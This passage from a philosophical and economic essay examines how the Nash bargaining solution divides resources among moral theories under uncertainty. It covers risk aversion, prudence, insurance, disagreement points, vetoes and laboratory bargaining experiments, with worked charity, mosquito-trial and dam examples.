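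Kaczmarek and colleagues show the difference with a donor, Jane, who is equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people is good, and anti-natalism, on which creating anyone is gravely wrong. She can give to a fertility charity, a contraception charity or a malaria charity. Giving all her money to the fertility charity scores 10 on total utilitarianism and −10 on anti-natalism. These scores are reversed for the contraception charity, and the malaria charity scores 3 on both theories. If the money is divided equally between the theories, half goes to fertility and half to contraception, the effects cancel out, and both theories score zero. Kaczmarek and colleagues use this outcome as the disagreement point, and the Nash solution is to give everything to the malaria charity.

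They then multiply anti-natalism's numbers by ten, which changes the unrescaled sum but not the Nash solution. With the original numbers, the sum favours the malaria charity by 3 to 0. With the larger ones, contraception scores 45 and malaria 16.5, so all the money goes to contraception, which total utilitarianism ranks worst.

Tiny credences raise the same problem. In another of their cases, a donor is almost certain that she should pay for malaria nets but has a very slight credence in a religion on which her money could save souls from eternal damnation. Suppose that credence is one in a thousand, and the same donation would save either one soul or one life. Maximizing the unrescaled sum sends her whole budget to the religious charity if a soul is worth more than 999 lives. If both theories are linear, the Nash rule with the anti-utopia point gives that charity 0.1% of the budget, whether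 a soul is worth a thousand lives or a trillion.

Philosophers call a rule fanatical if it lets tiny chances of enormous value determine the decision in this way. Kaczmarek and colleagues count avoiding fanaticism as a virtue of bargaining, though they admit that whether fanaticism is a mistake is still disputed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add that the Nash rule doesn't avoid it completely, because an improbable theory can still determine the decision if the disagreement point is terrible for the more credible theory.

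Small theories also benefit from the logarithm in the Nash rule. Because the logarithm falls without limit as a gain approaches zero, the rule will not leave a theory with nothing if some option gives every theory a gain. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, one act gives each of two equally credible theories an expected gain of 1.5, and another gives one theory 2 and the other 1. The sums are equal, but the Nash rule chooses the first act. The rule is therefore risk-averse about which theory is true, even though it usually gives less to a theory that is risk-averse about its own outcomes.

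Ignoring the size of the numbers is a drawback if the sizes mean something. Lloyd considers a theory that ranks everything as another theory does but makes every difference in choiceworthiness a hundred times as large. If the donor moved credence from the milder theory to the amplified one, nothing would change under Lloyd's own proposal or the Nash rule, though one might expect their shared recommendations to count for more.

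Lloyd responds that such comparisons between theories make no sense. His opponents MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord give the example of Laura, who used to think stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong and now thinks it outrageous. This seems to compare her old moral view with her new one, but Lloyd interprets it as a change in how theft compares with some benchmark wrong, such as killing, within each view. The Nash rule is sensitive to that kind of change, because the change alters the ratios between utility differences on a single theory's scale, but it isn't sensitive to a proportional increase in all of a theory's utilities.

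The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* gives an example of what the Nash solution leaves out. Two people want a prize that only one can have. The Nash solution is a fifty-fifty lottery whether the prize is a dollar for either winner or one dollar for the first person and ten for the second. Many people would think the second case is different. But a rule that accounted for the ten dollars would have to compare the two people's gains, and comparing moral theories in this way would again risk the bounded theory being swamped.

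### Should influence follow credence?

Scale invariance prevents other theories from outweighing a bounded theory just by using larger numbers, but the curvature of the bounded theory's utility function can still reduce its share. The defence of this smaller share is that money should go where it does more good by the standards of the theory receiving it, and a theory already 89% satisfied has little left to gain. Lloyd, however, sees no reason why the division should depend on how risk-averse each theory is.

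The strongest support for Lloyd's complaint is that the donor's 60% credence in the health theory is her confidence that the whole theory is true, including its treatment of risk. If she finds its caution implausible, she should already have lowered her credence, and cutting its funding further because it is cautious would count the same doubt twice. If she finds its caution entirely reasonable, the cut is even harder to explain.

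One can reply that the Nash rule doesn't treat caution as evidence against a theory. When two square-root theories bargain, each gets a share equal to its credence, although both are cautious. The share also depends on how much each theory would gain from additional money, which is separate from how likely the theory is to be true.

How convincing this is depends on the shape of the utility function. Lloyd's description of the donor's case excludes only risk-loving theories, so the health theory could have the utility function 1 − e^(−10h), where h is global health's share. With 60% credence in the health theory, the Nash rule then gives global health 25% of the budget, which leaves the health theory 92% satisfied. The 60/40 split would raise this to 99.8% but reduce the satisfaction of the linear future-generations theory from 75% to 40%. That split seems less obviously right here than in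 the original case.

Lloyd could answer that the percentages describe only how the health theory ranks gambles. This answer works only if the curve represents caution and not diminishing value.

The donor can try to find out whether the curve reflects caution or diminishing value by considering outcomes that are certain. If the last tenth of the budget saves as many lives as the first, and the theory gives those lives the same weight, the curve reflects caution alone. Many theories will probably combine caution with diminishing value, and then she can't work out from the utility function alone how much of the reduction to accept.

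Kaczmarek and colleagues also defend division by credence, but they mention two features of their main example that make it attractive: the two charities don't interfere with each other, and the gift is a high-stakes decision on both theories compared with the donor's other moral choices. Across a series of choices, they think it seems appropriate to give priority in each choice to the theories on which that choice matters more.

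The same reasoning can apply within one budget. The first tenth of the money is high-stakes for the exponential theory because it supplies 63% of the theory's possible utility, while the second half supplies less than 1%. If stakes are a reason to favour a theory in one decision over another, they also seem to be a reason to favour it for the first dollars but not the last. This argument depends on reading the utilities as measures of what matters, so it doesn't apply to pure caution.

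A fixed entitlement is hardest to defend when a theory's values are satiable. Suppose the housing theory starts with half the budget and needs only 30%. The remaining 20% of the budget has no value to it but could benefit its rival. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which George is torn between a demanding utilitarianism and a common-sense view that permits him either to give his savings to a malaria charity or to buy his dream car. They hold that he may do either with the common-sense view's portion, because that view gains nothing from a deal.

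Applied to the housing theory, their reasoning would allow the donor to pass on the spare 20%, but would not require it. The Nash rule with the anti-utopia point does require it, because passing the money on is better according to one theory and worse according to none. The Nash rule seems right here. If the donor kept paying for houses nobody needed because the money was the housing theory's share, she would be wasting it according to every theory she believes might be true.

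The principle that influence should follow credence can be applied to either money or satisfaction. An even split of the money leaves the housing theory completely satisfied but its linear rival only half satisfied. When both theories are linear, the two measures agree, which may be why dividing by credence seems so natural there. When the measures disagree, the donor needs more than credence to choose between them. The case for measuring influence in money is strongest when a theory is merely cautious, as the square-root health theory may be, and weakest when the theory is already satisfied.

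### Bargaining strength and fairness

An older objection to treating Nash's solution as fair involves a rich person and a poor person who can divide $100 if they agree and get nothing if they don't. The rich person's utility is linear over such a small sum, while the poor person badly needs the first few dollars and has square-root utility. The Nash solution gives $67 to the rich person and $33 to the poor one. The poor person gets less because they need the first few dollars so badly, which most people would regard as a reason to give them more.

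Amartya Sen similarly argued that when unemployed workers accept terrible wages because they would otherwise starve, their agreement does not make the wages just. John Rawls likewise denied that dividing things according to "threat advantage", the power to hold out, could be a conception of justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Barry objected that if the disagreement point reflects people's relative strength before any agreement, bargaining leaves little room for redistribution and fails even a minimal standard of impartiality.

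Parts of this objection don't carry over to moral theories. A theory can't be poor or hungry, so giving it a small share doesn't exploit it. The donor can also choose a disagreement point that gives neither theory a threat. But even with a neutral point such as anti-utopia, curvature lowers a theory's share. She therefore needs a reason to let fear of ruin determine how she divides her money, since it can look like mere weakness in bargaining.

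Nash's conditions can justify the rule without a story about bargaining only if the conditions are themselves fair. In *Fair bargains*, Mariotti tries to meet this demand by replacing Nash's controversial condition about removing losing options with Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen's principle of impartiality. This principle and independence from the choice of utility units together still single out the Nash solution, which Mariotti interprets as a fair scheme of arbitration.

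The principle compares outcomes after people swap places. Suppose one outcome gives two people utilities of 3 and 8, and another gives them 7 and 2. Swapping the people in the second outcome gives them 2 and 7, which is worse for both than 3 and 8. An impartial judge, who doesn't care which person gets which utility, should therefore reject the second outcome.

Two ways of dividing the budget between the square-root and linear components show how this leads to the Nash solution. An even split gives them utilities of 0.707 and 0.5, while the Nash division gives them 0.577 and 0.667. Neither division is better for both components, even if we swap the two utilities in one of them. But the unit for the square-root component is arbitrary, so we may multiply its utilities by 0.9. The even split then gives 0.636 and 0.5, and the Nash division gives 0.520 and 0.667. Swapping the Nash division's utilities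 gives 0.667 and 0.520, which are both higher than the even split's. The impartial judge must therefore reject the even split in these units, and in all others too, since her choice can't depend on the units.

The same argument works against any division other than the Nash solution. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two components' gains from the division we want to rule out, and y₁ and y₂ their gains from the Nash solution. We need a multiplier k for the first component's utilities such that k × y₁ > x₂ and y₂ > k × x₁. Such a k must lie between x₂/y₁ and y₂/x₁, so it exists exactly when y₁ × y₂ > x₁ × x₂. The Nash solution has the highest product, so the argument rules out every division with a lower one.

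If our credences are unequal, we can split the theories into equally credible copies, so that a 60/40 split becomes three copies of the health theory and two of the future-generations theory. Anbarci presents a later result in which a weaker version of Mariotti's impartiality condition is still enough to single out the Nash solution, so the solution doesn't depend on accepting the condition at full strength.

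This is a much better defence than a story about threats, but it assumes that an impartial judge should compare utility. If she compared money instead, she would have no reason to reject the even split. Both divisions use the whole budget, so swapping who gets which share can't make one division better for both recipients. The defence also requires that all choices of units be equally good. If some units made the two theories comparable, only those would matter, and the multiplier of 0.9 might have no justification.

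Mariotti (2000), in *An ethical interpretation of the Nash choice rule*, derives the Nash rule for the case in which utilities are comparable between people. He assumes impartiality and that choices should not respond to people's relative ability to turn resources into utility. On one natural reading, someone who gets ten times as much utility from every dollar should receive neither more nor less for that reason. This is attractive for moral theories, since it would stop a theory that assigns large utilities from outweighing a bounded one even if their scales were comparable. But multiplying utility by ten changes its scale without changing attitudes to gambles, whereas the square-root theory gets less money because of the shape of its utility function. Someone who shares Lloyd's view could accept that the size of a theory's utilities shouldn't affect its share, but still ask why its attitude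 to gambles should.

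## When risk aversion helps: risky agreements and other kinds of caution

The theorem that risk aversion weakens a bargainer assumes that the parties are dividing something riskless, but many moral choices involve gambles. Suppose someone asks the donor to help pay for a field trial of mosquitoes genetically modified not to carry malaria. The trial could save many lives, but it could also damage the local ecosystem. If her second theory is about protecting nature, agreeing to the trial is a gamble by that theory's standards, and it might turn out worse than refusing.

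Roth and Rothblum explain that caution can help when agreements are risky, because a more risk-averse player needs better terms before an agreement is worth accepting.

### A project that can fail

In this illustration, the donor has equal credence in the health theory and the conservation theory, and conservation starts with 1 unit of resources. If the trial goes ahead, it has a 50% chance of failing, which would leave conservation with 0.5 and health with nothing. If it succeeds, conservation ends up with 1 + t and health gets 3 − t, where t is the payment the two theories bargain over. If they don't agree, there is no trial, so conservation keeps its 1 unit and health gets nothing.

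If the conservation theory's utility is linear, its expected gain over disagreement is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 + t) − 1 = 0.5t − 0.25

which is positive only if t is above 0.5. The health theory, also linear, has an expected gain of 0.5 × (3 − t). The Nash product peaks halfway between the two theories' limits of 0.5 and 3, at t = 1.75.

If the conservation theory's utility is instead the logarithm of its resources, its expected gain is

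0.5 × log 0.5 + 0.5 × log(1 + t) = 0.5 × log((1 + t)/2)

and t must be above 1 before this is positive. The product now peaks at t ≈ 1.91, so the cautious theory gets better terms than the linear one.

This happens because the Nash rule compares percentage increases in gains. At t = 1.75, the cautious theory would still gain only a little from the trial, so a small increase in t raises that gain by a relatively large percentage. Its gain grows at a rate of 114% per unit of t, compared with 80% for a linear theory in the same position. Caution therefore raises the rate here, whereas it lowered the rate in the riskless case.

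The table adds two more cautious utility functions. The fourth column gives the guaranteed amount for conservation that would be exactly as good, on its theory, as the agreement.

| Conservation theory's utility | Lowest acceptable t | Agreed t | Sure amount as good as the agreement | Health's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (linear) | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.63 | 0.63 |
| log x | 1 | 1.91 | 1.21 | 0.55 |
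| −2/√x | 1.91 | 2.42 | 1.05 | 0.29 |
| −1/x | none | no trial | 1 | 0 |

As the theory becomes more cautious, it gets a larger payment when the trial succeeds, but the agreement becomes barely better than refusing. With the last utility function, no payment is large enough, because utility never rises above zero however much conservation receives, and even a utility of zero after success would only just make up for the possible loss. The donor therefore refuses to fund the trial, and the health theory loses all of its possible gain. Extreme caution gives a theory something like a veto here, although it left a theory with almost nothing when a safe budget was being divided.

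### When caution makes no difference

A gamble in the agreement isn't enough to help the cautious side. What matters is how its bad outcomes compare with disagreement. We can see this by letting two theories bargain over a probability instead of an amount. Suppose one of them wins with probability p and the other wins with probability 1 − p. Set the first theory's utility at 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, and let δ be its utility from disagreement on that scale. If its rival gets the same from losing as from disagreement, the Nash rule maximises

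(p − δ) × (1 − p)

and so p = (1 + δ)/2.

Suppose winning gives the first theory's cause 1 unit of money and losing gives it nothing. If disagreement also gives it nothing, δ is zero and each theory gets a 50% chance, however cautious it is. If disagreement gives it 0.25, losing is worse than disagreement, and a linear theory gets a 62.5% chance of winning. A square-root theory gets 75%, because a sure 0.25 is worth more on that theory. If disagreement gives it nothing but losing gives it 0.04, caution is a disadvantage again, and a linear theory gets a 48% chance while a square-root theory gets 37.5%.

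Volij and Winter describe a case in which risk aversion neither helps nor hurts. Two people divide 50 poker chips, each of which gives its owner a 1% chance of winning a dollar. If both obey expected utility theory, the Nash solution gives each of them 25 chips, whatever their attitudes to risk. The agreement is risky, but no outcome is worse than disagreement, and each extra chip adds the same expected utility as the last.

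### Insurance

The mosquito example also depends on there being no way to compensate conservation if the trial fails. Suppose instead that other money for the health theory's cause could pay for any damage. Since the health theory is linear, it loses nothing by taking on all the risk, and both theories can do better if conservation gets the same amount whether or not the trial succeeds.

Baqaee and Watt (2010), in *Sharing a Risky Cake*, prove this for two players who must agree how to divide a sum before they know how large it will be. If one is risk-neutral and the other risk-averse, the Nash solution effectively insures the risk-averse player, who gets the same amount in every outcome. They also prove that this amount falls as the player becomes more risk-averse. They conjecture that when both players are risk-averse, a player's expected share also falls as that player becomes more risk-averse.

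In the example, the trial leaves the two causes with an average total of 2.25. If conservation gets a fixed amount w, its gain is log w on the cautious theory and w − 1 on the linear one, while health's expected gain is 2.25 − w. The Nash rule then gives conservation 1.63 on the linear theory, the same as its average without insurance, and 1.56 on the cautious theory. Conservation therefore still gets less money on the cautious theory. But the cautious theory is much better off than without insurance, when the agreement was only as good as a sure 1.21. Health's expected gain also rises, from 0.55 to 0.69.

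This works only if the health side can hand over about 1.06 after a failed trial that brings it nothing. That may be possible if the donor keeps part of her budget in reserve and money can repair the damage. If the trial might wipe out a species, no reserve can compensate for the loss by the conservation theory's standards, so the original calculation applies. A cautious theory therefore has the most leverage when the possible harm is irreversible.

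The parties might also disagree about the odds. Baqaee and Watt show that full insurance is then no longer guaranteed, because an optimistic risk-averse player may take on more risk than a pessimistic one who likes gambling. Greater caution still lowers a risk-averse player's expected amount when the partner is risk-neutral. A donor who applies the same factual beliefs to all her theories can ignore this complication.

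### When disagreement is risky too

In the cases so far, the disagreement outcome has been riskless. *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Risky Outcomes* (Zilcha, Zhou and Safra, 1990) studies bargains in which both agreement and disagreement are uncertain. In these bargains too, a player can be worse off facing a more cautious opponent, contrary to the usual result.

In *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty*, Li, Sun and colleagues explain when this happens by converting every gamble into its certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a player considers equally good. They restrict the analysis to a family of utility functions for which the two players' certainty equivalents add up to the same total whenever they share risk efficiently. The players then divide a safe amount equal to the total certainty equivalent of agreement minus the certainty equivalents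 of disagreement.

If one player becomes more cautious, that player bargains less effectively over the surplus, which helps the opponent. The surplus also shrinks if the agreement is risky, because the player values a risky share less, and grows if the player's disagreement outcome is risky, because having no deal becomes less attractive. The opponent loses only if the surplus shrinks by enough to outweigh the benefit of facing a weaker bargainer.

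Li and colleagues work out an example with normally distributed risks and players whose aversion to a given gamble doesn't depend on their wealth. When two players share a risk efficiently, each carries a fraction of it that depends on the other's caution. If player 2 carries a fraction s, greater caution by player 2 can hurt player 1 only if

s² × (variance of the agreement) > (variance of player 2's disagreement outcome)

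Two equally cautious players each carry half the risk, so the agreement's variance must be more than four times that of disagreement. If player 1 is risk-neutral, player 2 carries none of the risk and the condition can never hold. This fits Baqaee and Watt's result and doesn't conflict with the mosquito example, in which the theories can't share the risk.

If the agreement is safe, Li and colleagues show that greater caution always helps the opponent, even if disagreement is risky. For example, a client who fails to agree with an insurer remains exposed to a possible loss, so a more cautious client accepts a worse contract. The donor's original budget has the same structure under the random dictator point, since only disagreement is a lottery. The square-root health theory therefore has both a worse fallback and a weaker position in that bargain.

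### Prudence

Adding risk to a player's outcome is different from making the player more averse to risk. In *Prudence in Bargaining*, White finds that a risk-averse player typically receives more when their own payoff becomes risky, and may even be better off than if it were safe.

The explanation involves prudence, which economists use to explain why people save more when their future income is uncertain. A utility function is prudent if the value of an extra dollar falls quickly when a person has little money and more slowly when they have a lot. For a prudent person, bad luck raises the value of the next dollar by more than good luck lowers it, so uncertainty raises that value on average. The square root and logarithm functions are both prudent.

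Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014), in *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, restate White's condition for the Nash solution. One player gets a fixed payment and the other, the residual claimant, gets whatever is left of an uncertain sum. If the claimant's utility at disagreement is zero, adding a small risk increases the claimant's average receipts when

−u′′′/u′′ > −u′/u

where u′′ and u′′′ are the second and third derivatives of utility. The left-hand side measures prudence. The right-hand side is always negative, so every risk-averse claimant who is also prudent meets the condition. In terms of the fear of ruin, the risk raises average marginal utility and lowers average utility, so it makes the claimant more willing to hold out.

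The effect can be large. When the square-root and linear components with equal weights divided a sure budget of 1, the square-root component got a third. Suppose instead that the budget is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1.4, the linear component gets a fixed payment y, and the square-root component gets the remainder. The best payment satisfies

y = 2 × √((0.6 − y) × (1.4 − y))

and is about 0.52. The square-root component now gets 0.48 on average. Its position is as good, by its own ranking of gambles, as a sure 0.37, which is better than the sure third it had before.

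Caution still reduces what the component receives. With the same uncertain budget, a linear residual claimant would get 0.50 on average, compared with 0.48 for the cautious one. The reduction is larger with a safe budget, from 0.50 to 0.33.

The result also depends on who has to carry the risk. The linear component could carry all of it without being worse off, and if the donor can arrange this, the Nash rule again gives the square-root component a sure third. The cautious component is therefore better off here without the option of insurance, whereas the conservation theory was worse off without it. The prudence effect matters mainly when circumstances fix who gets the remainder. For example, the donor may have pledged a fixed sum to one cause each year before she knows what she will earn.

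### Caution in the weighting of probabilities

A moral theory's caution can also lie in how it weights probabilities, as in Yaari's dual theory, which Volij and Winter use. The utility of a sure amount is then the amount itself. A gamble that pays the entire budget with probability p and otherwise nothing is worth g(p), where g runs from 0 to 1. For a risk-averse theory g is convex, so an uncertain prize gets a weight below its probability. The value of a gamble with several possible outcomes is the sum of each extra slice of money multiplied by g of the chance of getting at least that much. If g(p) = p², for instance, a coin toss for the whole budget is worth 0.25, and a guaranteed 0.2 plus a coin toss for another 0.6 is worth 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.35. Rank-dependent utility is more general and allows both weighted probabilities and curved utility.

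Two versions of the donor's health theory can be equally cautious about a coin toss between the entire budget and nothing, valuing it the same as a sure quarter of the budget. One version follows expected utility theory with square-root utility, and the other is a dual theory with g(p) = p². If the health theory has 60% credence, its rival has linear utility, and the disagreement point is the anti-utopia point, maximizing the Nash product gives the square-root version 43% of the budget and the dual version 60%. The dual version's utility for a sure share equals the share itself, so its caution doesn't affect the calculation.

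The dual version therefore gives Lloyd the 60/40 split he wants, but only because the disagreement point contains no gamble. Under the random dictator point, the dual version considers a 60% chance of the whole budget to be worth 0.6² = 0.36. The Nash rule then maximises

(h − 0.36)^0.6 × (0.6 − h)^0.4

where h is global health's share, and the answer is just over 50%. That is almost exactly what the square-root version gets with the same disagreement point.

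Volij and Winter also find cases in which greater risk aversion increases a bargainer's share, but these involve people who like risk. Two risk-loving dual theorists are better off gambling for the whole sum than dividing it, so the Nash solution is a lottery. Someone with g(p) = √p gets a one-third chance of winning against a risk-neutral opponent. If that person becomes more risk-averse, so that g(p) = p^0.75, the chance rises to 43%. Further increases in risk aversion raise it until the person is risk-neutral and has an even chance, and beyond that point caution has no effect. Since few moral theories recommend gambling for its own sake, this reversal is less useful to the donor than the finding that more caution has no effect among cautious theories.

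Even that result depends on how we extend Nash's rule. Under expected utility theory, maximising the product of gains gives the same answer as a definition that Ariel Rubinstein, Zvi Safra and William Thomson proposed. In their definition, whenever one person would risk a breakdown to get some alternative to the agreement, the other would run the same risk to keep it. Under dual theories, the two definitions give different answers. Volij and Winter show that, in a game with a small risk of breakdown, a dual theorist with g(p) = p² behaves like someone with square-root utility. Against a linear rival with equal weight, such a component therefore gets one half under the product rule but one third under the definition based on breakdown. Since the donor's theories face no risk of breakdown, she has little reason to prefer the second definition.

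Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model allows only theories that obey expected utility theory, so it excludes the dual version. Volij and Winter argue that Nash's conditions are just as reasonable for dual theories. But their proof relies on mixing amounts of money, which suits a divisible budget better than a choice between two indivisible policies. If the donor can combine two policies only by drawing lots, a cautious dual theory discounts the chance of its preferred policy, and the set of available utilities may no longer have the convex shape that Nash's theorem requires. Volij and Winter also report that Safra and Itzhak Zilcha studied a much wider class of alternatives to expected utility and found no general answer about whether caution helps or hurts. So allowing more kinds of moral theory into the bargain makes the effect of caution harder to predict.

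### Laboratory evidence

Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1988), in *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, ran three experiments to test the prediction that risk aversion is a disadvantage except when an agreement can turn out worse than disagreement. Subjects bargained freely over simple lotteries and got the disagreement outcome if they missed a strict deadline. The results supported the prediction, but Murnighan and colleagues thought that risk aversion, at the stakes they used, might matter less than the focal points of earlier experiments (divisions that stand out, such as an equal split).

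Volij and Winter call this support mild. They add that the deadline makes the experiment resemble a game with a risk of breakdown, in which expected utility and the dual theory both predict that caution is a disadvantage. So we can't tell from the experiment which kind of caution the subjects had.

Embrey and colleagues measured the effect in more detail, using the arrangement where one player gets a fixed payment and the other takes the remainder. In their first experiment, 48 students in Maastricht bargained in pairs for ten rounds over a sum that was either exactly €20 or uncertain with an average of €20. Each pair had four minutes to agree on the fixed payment, and got nothing if they failed. Afterwards, the researchers estimated each student's risk aversion from their choices about gambles.

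| Possible sums | Average agreed fixed payment | Rounds without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| €20 | €10.16 | 4.2% |
| €16, €20 or €24 | €9.68 | 6.2% |
| €16 or €24 | €9.61 | 14.6% |
| €12, €20 or €28 | €9.09 | 10.4% |
| €12 or €28 | €8.80 | 18.8% |

As White's theory predicts, the fixed payment fell as the sum became riskier, so the residual claimants got more on average. More cautious players did worse in either role. Embrey and colleagues estimate that replacing a risk-neutral recipient of the fixed payment with one who has square-root utility lowers that payment by only about €1. Under the Nash solution, the same change would lower it by €3.33 if the sum were a safe €20 and the other player had linear utility. When the sum was certain, nearly all pairs split it equally.

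Caution cost the residual claimants much less when the sum was risky. According to the estimates, the same change in utility cost a claimant about 80 cents with the safe sum but less than 10 cents with the riskiest one. In the prudence calculation, too, caution hurts the cautious player much less when that player's outcome is uncertain.

The theory also predicts that more cautious claimants will be better off with a risky sum, but in the experiment the less cautious ones benefited. Embrey and colleagues suggest that people agreed to payments that would compensate a typical claimant for the risk, which overcompensated those who hardly minded it. In later sessions, claimants could choose between two sums before bargaining, and they chose the safer one two thirds of the time. These results don't test Roth and Rothblum's reversal, because even the smallest sum was larger than the average payment,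 so a claimant who agreed to a typical payment still did better than with no deal.

Dickinson, in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, points out that slight optimism can hide risk aversion in such experiments. Suppose that failing to agree gives a bargainer an even chance of $100 or $200. Someone with square-root utility should accept any settlement above about $146, but will hold out for $150 if they think the chance of $200 is 54%. Dickinson measured both optimism and risk aversion, and found that the average subject was risk-averse but optimistic, and that optimism had the stronger effect. There was some evidence that risk-averse subjects took less aggressive positions and earned less, but risk aversion had no significant effect on how often people failed to agree.

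These experiments suggest that the effects are real but smaller than the formula implies, partly because people are drawn to equal splits. When a donor applies the Nash formula to her own theories, no such preference reduces the effects, so a cautious theory could lose more in her calculation than a cautious person would in the laboratory.

### Safe budgets and gambles in moral choice

Splitting an ordinary charity budget usually resembles dividing something safe, so a theory with concave utility will probably get a smaller share. Uncertainty about results doesn't by itself make a donation the sort of gamble that favours caution. The donor's clinics may save fewer lives than she hopes, but if the health theory would otherwise get no money, even a disappointing clinic is better by its standards than disagreement.

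The mosquito trial is different because it risks something the conservation theory would keep if the donor refused. The same is true of a new drug that might harm the patients it is meant to help, or a dam that might flood a valley. In these cases, a cautious theory can demand better terms if the donor can't compensate for the loss afterwards.

The benefit of caution also depends on using refusal as the disagreement point. Suppose the donor uses the anti-utopia point for the mosquito trial instead, and the worst option for conservation is a trial with no payment (t = 0). Conservation's disagreement utility is then its expected utility from that trial. The Nash rule gives t = 1.5 if conservation's utility is linear and only 1.22 if it is logarithmic. The trial is as dangerous as before, but caution now makes conservation's terms worse because the fallback in the calculation is no longer leaving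 nature alone.

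## What happens without agreement, and who owns the resources

In the mosquito trial, changing the disagreement point from refusal to the anti-utopia point cut the cautious conservation theory's payment from 1.91 to 1.22, although the trial was just as dangerous. The donor needs a reason to choose one disagreement point over another, but no fact about the world provides one, because her theories never negotiate and so never fail to agree.

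Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would accept whichever disagreement point makes the rule give sensible advice. They also mention doing nothing, or doing whatever is best apart from morality, as possibilities. Lloyd instead thinks the point should follow from an account of what each theory is entitled to before bargaining starts.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who runs a grant programme and can fund cash transfers to poor communities, a campaign for veganism, or an attempt to eradicate a local disease that mostly affects people but also harms some animals. He splits his credence equally between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. The three projects score 10, 20 and 15 on the all-species theory, and 10, 0 and 9 on the humans-only theory. If the disagreement point is the anti-utopia point, where each theory gets its worst available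 outcome, the Nash rule selects the eradication project.

Then a fourth applicant proposes to look for migraine drugs by injecting rats with a huge number of random chemicals, which scores −50 on the all-species theory and 0 on the other. Neither theory favours this project, but it lowers the all-species theory's worst available utility from 10 to −50. The product is now 65 × 9 = 585 for eradication and 60 × 10 = 600 for cash transfers, so the money goes to cash transfers. Adding an option that scores very badly on the all-species theory has reduced that theory's influence.

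Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would avoid this by taking the worst utility only from options on the Pareto frontier, where no theory can do better without another doing worse. The problem matters for theories that prioritize avoiding harm, since they are the most likely to rate some option as appalling.

### Three disagreement points for one budget

For the square-root health theory with 60% credence and a linear rival, the anti-utopia point gives global health 43% of the budget. The random dictator point gives it about 50%. The two theories' gains over that lottery are √h − 0.6 and 0.6 − h, so the balance condition is

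0.6 × [1/(2√h)] / (√h − 0.6) = 0.4 / (0.6 − h)

If we write s for √h and clear the fractions, this becomes 0.7s² − 0.24s − 0.18 = 0. The positive solution is s ≈ 0.707, so h = s² ≈ 0.499, and global health gets 49.9% of the budget.

The lottery gives both theories a better fallback than anti-utopia does, and the two improvements have opposite effects on global health's share. Global health would get 72% if only the health theory could fall back on the lottery's utility, and 26% if only its rival could.

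Most of the health theory's remaining loss comes from how little it values the lottery, which it ranks equal to a guaranteed 36% of the budget. Its rival will concede up to 60%, so 24 percentage points are open to negotiation. The health theory gets about 14 of them, or 58%, which is close to its credence. Curvature barely affects how the theories divide the gain here, but it substantially lowers the health theory's starting point.

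A third possibility is to let each theory control a share of the money equal to its credence and spend it without the other's consent. If they fail to agree, the money is then certain to be split 60/40. Any other division is worse according to one of the theories, so bargaining also leads to 60/40. The illustrative figures below extend the comparison to other utility functions of the form h^a, still with 60% credence and a linear rival.

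| Exponent a | Anti-utopia | Random dictator | Ownership by credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 53% | 56% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 27% | 37% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 20% | 60% |

### Inaction as a veto

Using inaction as the disagreement point, which may seem natural for a cautious decision-maker, gives the donor the same split as the anti-utopia point. If she gives to neither cause, both theories are as badly off as they are at the anti-utopia point, so global health again gets 43%. The two points are no longer equivalent when one of the theories ranks inaction first.

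Suppose a planner has to choose the height of a dam, from x = 0 for no dam to x = 1 for full height. A human welfare theory treats each metre as equally useful and assigns utility x. A conservation theory assigns utility −x², because each metre floods more land than the one below it. The conservation theory is cautious about height, since it ranks a half-height dam above a coin toss between a full dam and none.

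Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider an agreement only if every theory ranks it at least as high as disagreement. If disagreement means no dam, the conservation theory ranks a dam of any height below that, so the planner builds nothing. This holds even if the planner has 99% credence in the welfare theory, because the requirement rules out every dam before the credences are applied as exponents.

If the default without agreement is a full dam, the welfare theory has the veto instead, and the planner can't lower the dam at all. The table shows the chosen height for four disagreement points, calculated for illustration.

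| Disagreement point | Cautious conservation theory, 50% credence | Linear conservation theory, 50% credence | Cautious conservation theory, 5% credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dam | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Full dam | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Anti-utopia | 58% | 50% | 95% |
| Random dictator | 61% | 50% | 97% |

The veto depends only on which option a theory ranks first, so a linear conservation theory has the same veto as a cautious one. The veto is therefore a poor remedy for the disadvantage that curvature causes. It protects any theory that favors the status quo, even for bad reasons, and does nothing for a cautious theory that recommends a change.

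It is also unclear what "doing nothing" means. If the builders are already at work, the planner who does nothing gets a full dam. To argue that the conservation theory should still have the veto, we would have to count stopping the builders as doing nothing, and the theories are likely to disagree about that sort of moral judgement.

Side payments weaken the veto. If the planner can restore a wetland elsewhere, the conservation theory may rank a low dam plus the wetland above no dam, which leaves room to bargain. In the earlier mosquito trial, where the conservation theory could receive a payment, its refusal worked as a veto only when it was too cautious for any payment to be enough.

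### When a low-credence theory wins outright

A veto preserves the status quo, but a badly chosen disagreement point can also let an improbable theory force a change. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Heiyau is almost sure that insects aren't sentient but knows that about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time. Under expected choiceworthiness, that number could lead her to spend nearly everything on reducing insect suffering.

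To see when the Nash rule would do the same, let theory 1 be the probable theory, which favours an ordinary project a₁, and let theory 2 be the improbable one, which favours the insect project a₂. Heiyau can choose either project or a lottery between them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the rule selects a₂ outright if

p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂)) / (u₁(a₂) − u₁(d))] × [(u₂(a₂) − u₂(d)) / (u₂(a₂) − u₂(a₁))]

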